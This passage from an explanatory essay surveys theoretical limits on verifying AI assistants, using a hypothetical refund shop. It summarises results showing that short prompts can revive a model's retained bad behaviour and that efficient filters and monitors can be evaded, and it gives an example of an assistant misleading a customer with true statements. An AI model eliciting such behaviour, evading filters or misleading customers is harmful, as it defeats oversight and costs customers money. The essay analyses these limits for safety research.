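In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin removed the limit on length and proved that emptiness is then EXPSPACE-complete for a class of transformers. In the worst case, the memory needed to solve it grows exponentially with the size of the transformer and, under standard assumptions, the time grows doubly exponentially. Deciding whether two of these transformers always give the same answer is equally hard, so a shop could not rely on an efficient general method for proving that an update had changed nothing.

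The theorem applies under these conditions:

- Each attention step copies information from exactly one position in the text, the one with the highest score. Most language models instead take a weighted average over many positions, known as softmax attention.
- The arithmetic may use a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does.
- The text may be of any length.
- The transformer's only information about word order comes from *masking*, which limits each position to looking at earlier ones or at later ones.
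- If several earlier positions tie for the highest score, the transformer chooses the latest. The mirror image of this arrangement is just as hard.

The proof uses the transformer to check the record of a long computation. Each memory cell in the record carries a binary label. When the transformer reads a cell, it finds the most recent earlier cell with the same label and checks that the change between them is legal. Labels of *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ cells, so a small transformer can check a computation that uses an enormous amount of memory. Deciding whether the transformer accepts any text is therefore equivalent to deciding whether that computation can succeed.

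For some of these transformers, the shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, although the transformer's size grows only polynomially with *n*. When *n* = 10, 2^(2ⁿ) has 309 digits. No context window could hold a text that long, so a violation that required one would never happen in the refund shop. The version of the problem with a length limit is more relevant to a deployed assistant.

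How the transformer breaks ties also matters. If it chooses the earliest position instead of the latest, Bergsträßer and colleagues can solve the problem in nondeterministic exponential time, which is still impractical but probably easier. According to *Unique Hard Attention* (2025), transformers with softmax attention and finite precision can recognise exactly the same sets of texts as transformers that choose the earliest position. But they may need to be larger or smaller to do so, and the difficulty of verification depends on size. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the softmax case open.

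He et al. cite the EXPSPACE result as a reason for their design, which checks replies against a record of the conversation instead of verifying the network. But the result does not prove that verifying any particular chatbot is infeasible.

### Where undecidability enters

Some questions have no general method of solution at all, even with unlimited time. One way to reach them is to let a transformer's precision grow with the length of its input. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, showed that transformers can then compare polynomials in the numbers of times that different tokens occur. For example, one could accept a text exactly when it contains at least one *a*, one *b* and one *c*, and the counts satisfy:

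(number of a's)³ + (number of b's)³ = (number of c's)³

This transformer accepts no input, but showing this requires a case of Fermat's Last Theorem. No algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Therefore no algorithm can decide for every transformer of this kind whether it accepts any input, even with softmax attention and only two attention layers. This undecidability result does not apply to a model whose numbers have a fixed size.

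Memory outside the model has a similar effect. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that finite-precision transformers are not *Turing-complete*, which means they cannot carry out every possible computation. But an assistant may also write notes and read them later. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a way to store the complete state of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, in summaries that a model writes for itself. If such notes could grow forever, deciding whether the assistant will ever break a rule could be as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do for every program. A shop can avoid this by limiting the size of the notes, but it then faces the finite problem that is too large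 to search.

A question about a single reply can also be undecidable if the reply contains a program. Suppose a customer asks for a program to add up her returns, and the shop forbids any program that ever prints a wrong total. A program might run a long calculation and print a wrong total only if the calculation finishes, so a checker would have to know whether it finishes. More generally, *Rice's theorem* shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property concerns only what programs compute and some programs have it while others don't.

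Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, apply Rice's theorem to rules about the programs that a language model reads or writes. They acknowledge that the theorem does not technically apply to real computers, whose memory is limited, but point out that detecting malicious software is difficult in practice too. The theorem still allows a cautious checker that rejects every program it cannot prove acceptable. Compilers already check types this way, and as a result they reject some correct programs.

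A second theorem by Glukhov and colleagues covers replies of limited length. If a text counts as forbidden because of what its reader can learn from it, and the checker has no information about how the reader will interpret it, the checker has to forbid either every text or none. The proof assumes a model that can follow any instruction about how to express its output. The theorem shows that the words of a reply do not always determine what it conveys. A shop could avoid this problem by letting the assistant choose only from replies that staff had approved in advance, but Glukhov and colleagues note that this makes the model less useful.

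*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no finite verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy if the cases can be arbitrarily complex, however much computing power is available. Complexity here is roughly the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The limit is on completeness, so a verifier could still be right about every case it certifies. A shop could also design its payment program to be simple enough to certify.

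### Any behaviour the model retains

Training can make a language model much less likely to misbehave, but it may not remove the behaviour altogether. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain conditions a user can bring such a behaviour back. They treat the model's probability distribution P over texts as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

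P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

The weight α is the bad component's share before anyone has written anything. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- Every sentence has a true score for the behaviour in question, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).
- α is greater than zero.
- The average score of the bad component is at most γ, a negative number, whatever text comes before.
- The two components stay different. However much text the bad component has already written, its next sentence is on average more likely under P₋ than under P₊, by a margin of more than β on a logarithmic scale.

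Then for any small number ε, there is a prompt after which the average score of the whole model is below γ + ε. The prompt needs no more than this many sentences:

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The text so far is evidence about which component is writing, so the bad component's share can grow during a conversation. Because α appears only inside a logarithm, making the behaviour much rarer adds little to the length. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β is between 5 and 20 for models in the Llama family. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, a bad component with a weight of one in a billion gives a length of about 4.9 sentences. If training made that weight a thousand times smaller, the length would rise to only about 6.3 sentences.

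A further theorem covers conversations, with stronger assumptions about how the two components differ. When the assistant refuses, its own words become evidence for the good component, so the user has to write more, by an amount that grows with the length of the assistant's replies. Under these assumptions, firm refusals delay the eventual failure but do not prevent it. Generating several replies and sending the best one also helps little. With β = 5, choosing from 100 replies lengthens the required prompt by less than one sentence.

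In an experiment with Llama 2 13B, a chat model from 2023, behaviour worsened at roughly the length the theory predicted. Nobody can extract the components of a real model, so Wolf and colleagues replaced P₋ with a second copy of the model that they had trained to behave badly. The experiment shows that the theory can describe a real model, but it does not show that current models are such mixtures.

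According to the paper's abstract, the result covers any behaviour with a nonzero probability, but the theorem also requires the assistant to have a component that behaves badly after every prompt. Suppose the refund assistant makes a false promise in one reply out of 1,000, purely by chance, whatever the customer writes. No prompt makes the false promise more likely, and the theorem doesn't apply because the assistant has no such component. To apply the theorem to a particular assistant, someone would have to show that it has such a component.

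Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length might, in theory, offer protection. But a shop could not use their formula to calculate a safe limit, because it gives a length sufficient to cause misbehaviour, and a shorter prompt might also cause it. The theorem does not apply to the separate payment program, which does not rely on what the assistant writes.

### Filters weaker than the model

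A shop can use a separate filter to screen customers' messages or the assistant's replies instead of relying on the model's training. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that no efficient filter can protect every model. The filter in their main theorem learns by sending the model test prompts, but once in use, it cannot inspect the model's internals. It also has to let most innocent messages through, since otherwise it could block everything.

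The table summarises four of their results. Each shows that, for some models, a filter of the stated kind cannot distinguish harmful texts from innocent ones.

| What the filter reads | Filters covered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | those that run much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist. |
| Prompts, when the model and the user share a secret | all efficient filters | One-way functions exist. |
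| Prompts, when the model has a public encryption key | all efficient filters | Public-key encryption exists. |
| Replies | all efficient filters, including some that run longer than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist, and harm depends on facts that the filter cannot look up. |

A *time-lock puzzle* is a cryptographic problem that anyone can solve, but only after a set amount of computing time. A *one-way function* is easy to calculate and hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe both exist, but nobody has proved it.

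Ball and colleagues admit that the models they construct behave in contrived ways, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them, as in a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a system of automated contracts. This is a good reason to take the theorems seriously, but a proof that some model defeats every low-compute filter does not establish that the refund assistant does. The shop would have to study its own assistant to find out, and a full proof would face the computational limits described above.

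The main theorem also does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the shop would then have to trust the filter, and ask why it would not use the filter instead of the model. One possible answer is that two models may rarely fail in the same conversation, which would make the second worth its cost. The shop could test this on its own assistant.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a chat window with only a few buttons, because the proof requires a large variety of innocent prompts and the buttons don't provide it.

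### Misleading a customer with true sentences

Even with unlimited computing power and honest customers, a verifier needs a requirement to check. "Harmful", "misleading" and "manipulative" have no agreed formal definition. Suppose Ana returns her kettle and asks about her money. The assistant replies:

"Store credit is available immediately. Refunds to a card can take up to 14 days. Many customers choose store credit."

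Every sentence is true. But refunds to Ana's card nearly always arrive within two days, and the credit expires after a month. She concludes that she will have to wait two weeks for her money, takes the credit and never uses it. Most people would say the assistant misled her.

A rule against false statements would allow this reply. So would the sentence scores that Wolf and colleagues assume, if each sentence were scored separately, because none of the three sentences is objectionable by itself. A rule requiring the assistant to state every relevant fact would forbid the omission, but somebody would have to define "relevant", and too broad a definition could make the reply so long that Ana missed the expiry date.

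The shop could instead define a reply as misleading if the customer believes something false after reading it. But Ana's beliefs are not in the transcript, and this definition would also count a clear answer as misleading if a careless reader misunderstood it. A definition based on the assistant's intentions would bring back the problem of finding beliefs and intentions in a program.

Manipulation need not involve a false belief. An assistant might truthfully tell a customer three times that an offer of extra credit ends at midnight. The first mention is useful, but the third may be pressure. People disagree about when useful information becomes pressure, and the answer may depend on how easily the customer gives in.

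What the shop can do is choose a narrower rule that a checker can apply. For example, a customer may not accept store credit until the assistant has told her the usual time for a card refund and the expiry date of the credit:

¬accept_credit W (told_card_time ∧ told_expiry)

This is an ordinary precedence rule, and a program could enforce it by displaying both facts next to the "Accept" button. The proof would show that Ana received the information, but the assistant could still tell her that card refunds "often go wrong".

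The harm may also lie entirely outside the conversation. Suppose two customers receive identical replies and both accept store credit. One shops there every week and loses nothing, while the other needed the money for her rent. A formula evaluated only on the transcript must classify both conversations the same way, so if it is meant to detect harm, it must be wrong about one of them. In the theorem of Ball and colleagues on filtering replies, harm likewise depends on facts about the world that are not available to the model or the filter in advance. They suggest that in some situations the only way to judge an action's harm is to carry it out.

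A shop could record later events, such as complaints and unused credit, to help it improve the rule, but only after some customers had lost money. *Containment Verification* (2026), which concerns guarantees about an AI system's actions, places truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation outside what such guarantees can cover.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think that formal guarantees can eventually cover far more than a payment program. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach with three parts: a *world model* that predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the world model. The proof may bound the probability of a violation instead of ruling it out.

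The shop already has a small world model (the refund model, with 25 reachable states), a specification (rule 1) and a verifier (the model checker). To extend the guarantee to Ana's store credit, the shop would need a world model that predicted what customers come to believe and do after reading a reply, and a specification that distinguished persuasion from manipulation.

Supporters regard this as a research problem, not an impossibility. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area. It notes that sound models of how AI systems affect the world "remain challenging to construct" but could allow precise reasoning about those effects. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents can learn such models from experience and build a symbolic version that a verifier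 can analyse. It cites earlier work in which researchers measured how far a learned model departed from its environment. As with the learned barriers, a guarantee would need a limit on this error that held for everything a customer might write.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys research on world models in general and concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a model is safe to use. Errors can enter through observations, memory, planning or feedback, and later updates can preserve them. A world model that correctly predicted the reactions of 99% of customers could still be wrong about exactly the ones the assistant misleads.

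Ball and colleagues argue that their theorem on filtering replies also applies to a related proposal, the "Scientist AI" of Bengio and colleagues (2025), which would explain the world without pursuing goals and could check the actions of other AI systems. They conclude that even a checker more powerful than the system it oversees could miss dangerous outputs. The objection is strong against a checker that sees only outputs and works for any system. It is weaker against the 2024 proposal, because a designer who builds a system with verification in mind can reject any design that the verifier cannot prove safe.

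Dantas and colleagues consider specification the main difficulty. The two open problems they rank highest are translating requirements into formal language without changing their meaning and enforcing safety over whole plans instead of single actions. A more accurate world model would not solve the translation problem.

The largest practical attempt, the Safeguarded AI programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched under Dalrymple, has changed direction. Its Technical Area 2 was meant to develop a general-purpose method for producing AI systems with such guarantees, but ARIA has cancelled it, according to the agency's *Safeguarded AI*. In an interview published in November (ARIA, 2025), the programme's leaders said they had stopped selecting a team and had widened the work on tools, which had focused on controlling physical systems, to include verifying software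 and hardware. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes plans for an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents would use to produce formally verified products, and the programme will apply its tools to cybersecurity. Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser.

ARIA attributes the change to rapid progress in AI, not to any failure of world models. It cancelled the general-purpose part before a team had built anything, so the decision is not evidence that the method cannot work. But ARIA has not tested the most ambitious claim. The money is going to software instead, where engineers can often state the requirement exactly and the code they verify is itself a formal object.

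For the refund shop, this work could make it easier to prove that the payment program never refunds an order twice. A similar guarantee about Ana's store credit would require two things that neither side has produced: a model of customers with a proven limit on its errors, and a definition of "misleading" that customers, shops and courts would accept.
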